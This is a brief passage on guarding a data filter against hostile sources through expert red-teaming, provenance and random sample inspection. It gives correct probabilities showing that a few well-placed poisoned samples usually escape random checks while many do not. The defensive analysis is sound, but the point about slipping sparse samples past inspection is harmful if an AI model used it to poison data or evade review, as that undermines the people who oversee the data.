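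For data from potentially hostile sources, the designer should ask people who know how the filter works to try to defeat it, and judge the filter by their most successful attempt. It also helps to know where the data came from and to inspect samples at random, because an expert can't predict which samples will be checked. If the designer inspects 5% of samples thoroughly enough to recognise a harmful one, an expert who supplies 50 harmful samples has only an 8% chance that none of them will be inspected. With five harmful samples, the chance is 77%, so random checks work well against frequent sabotage but poorly against a few well-placed samples.
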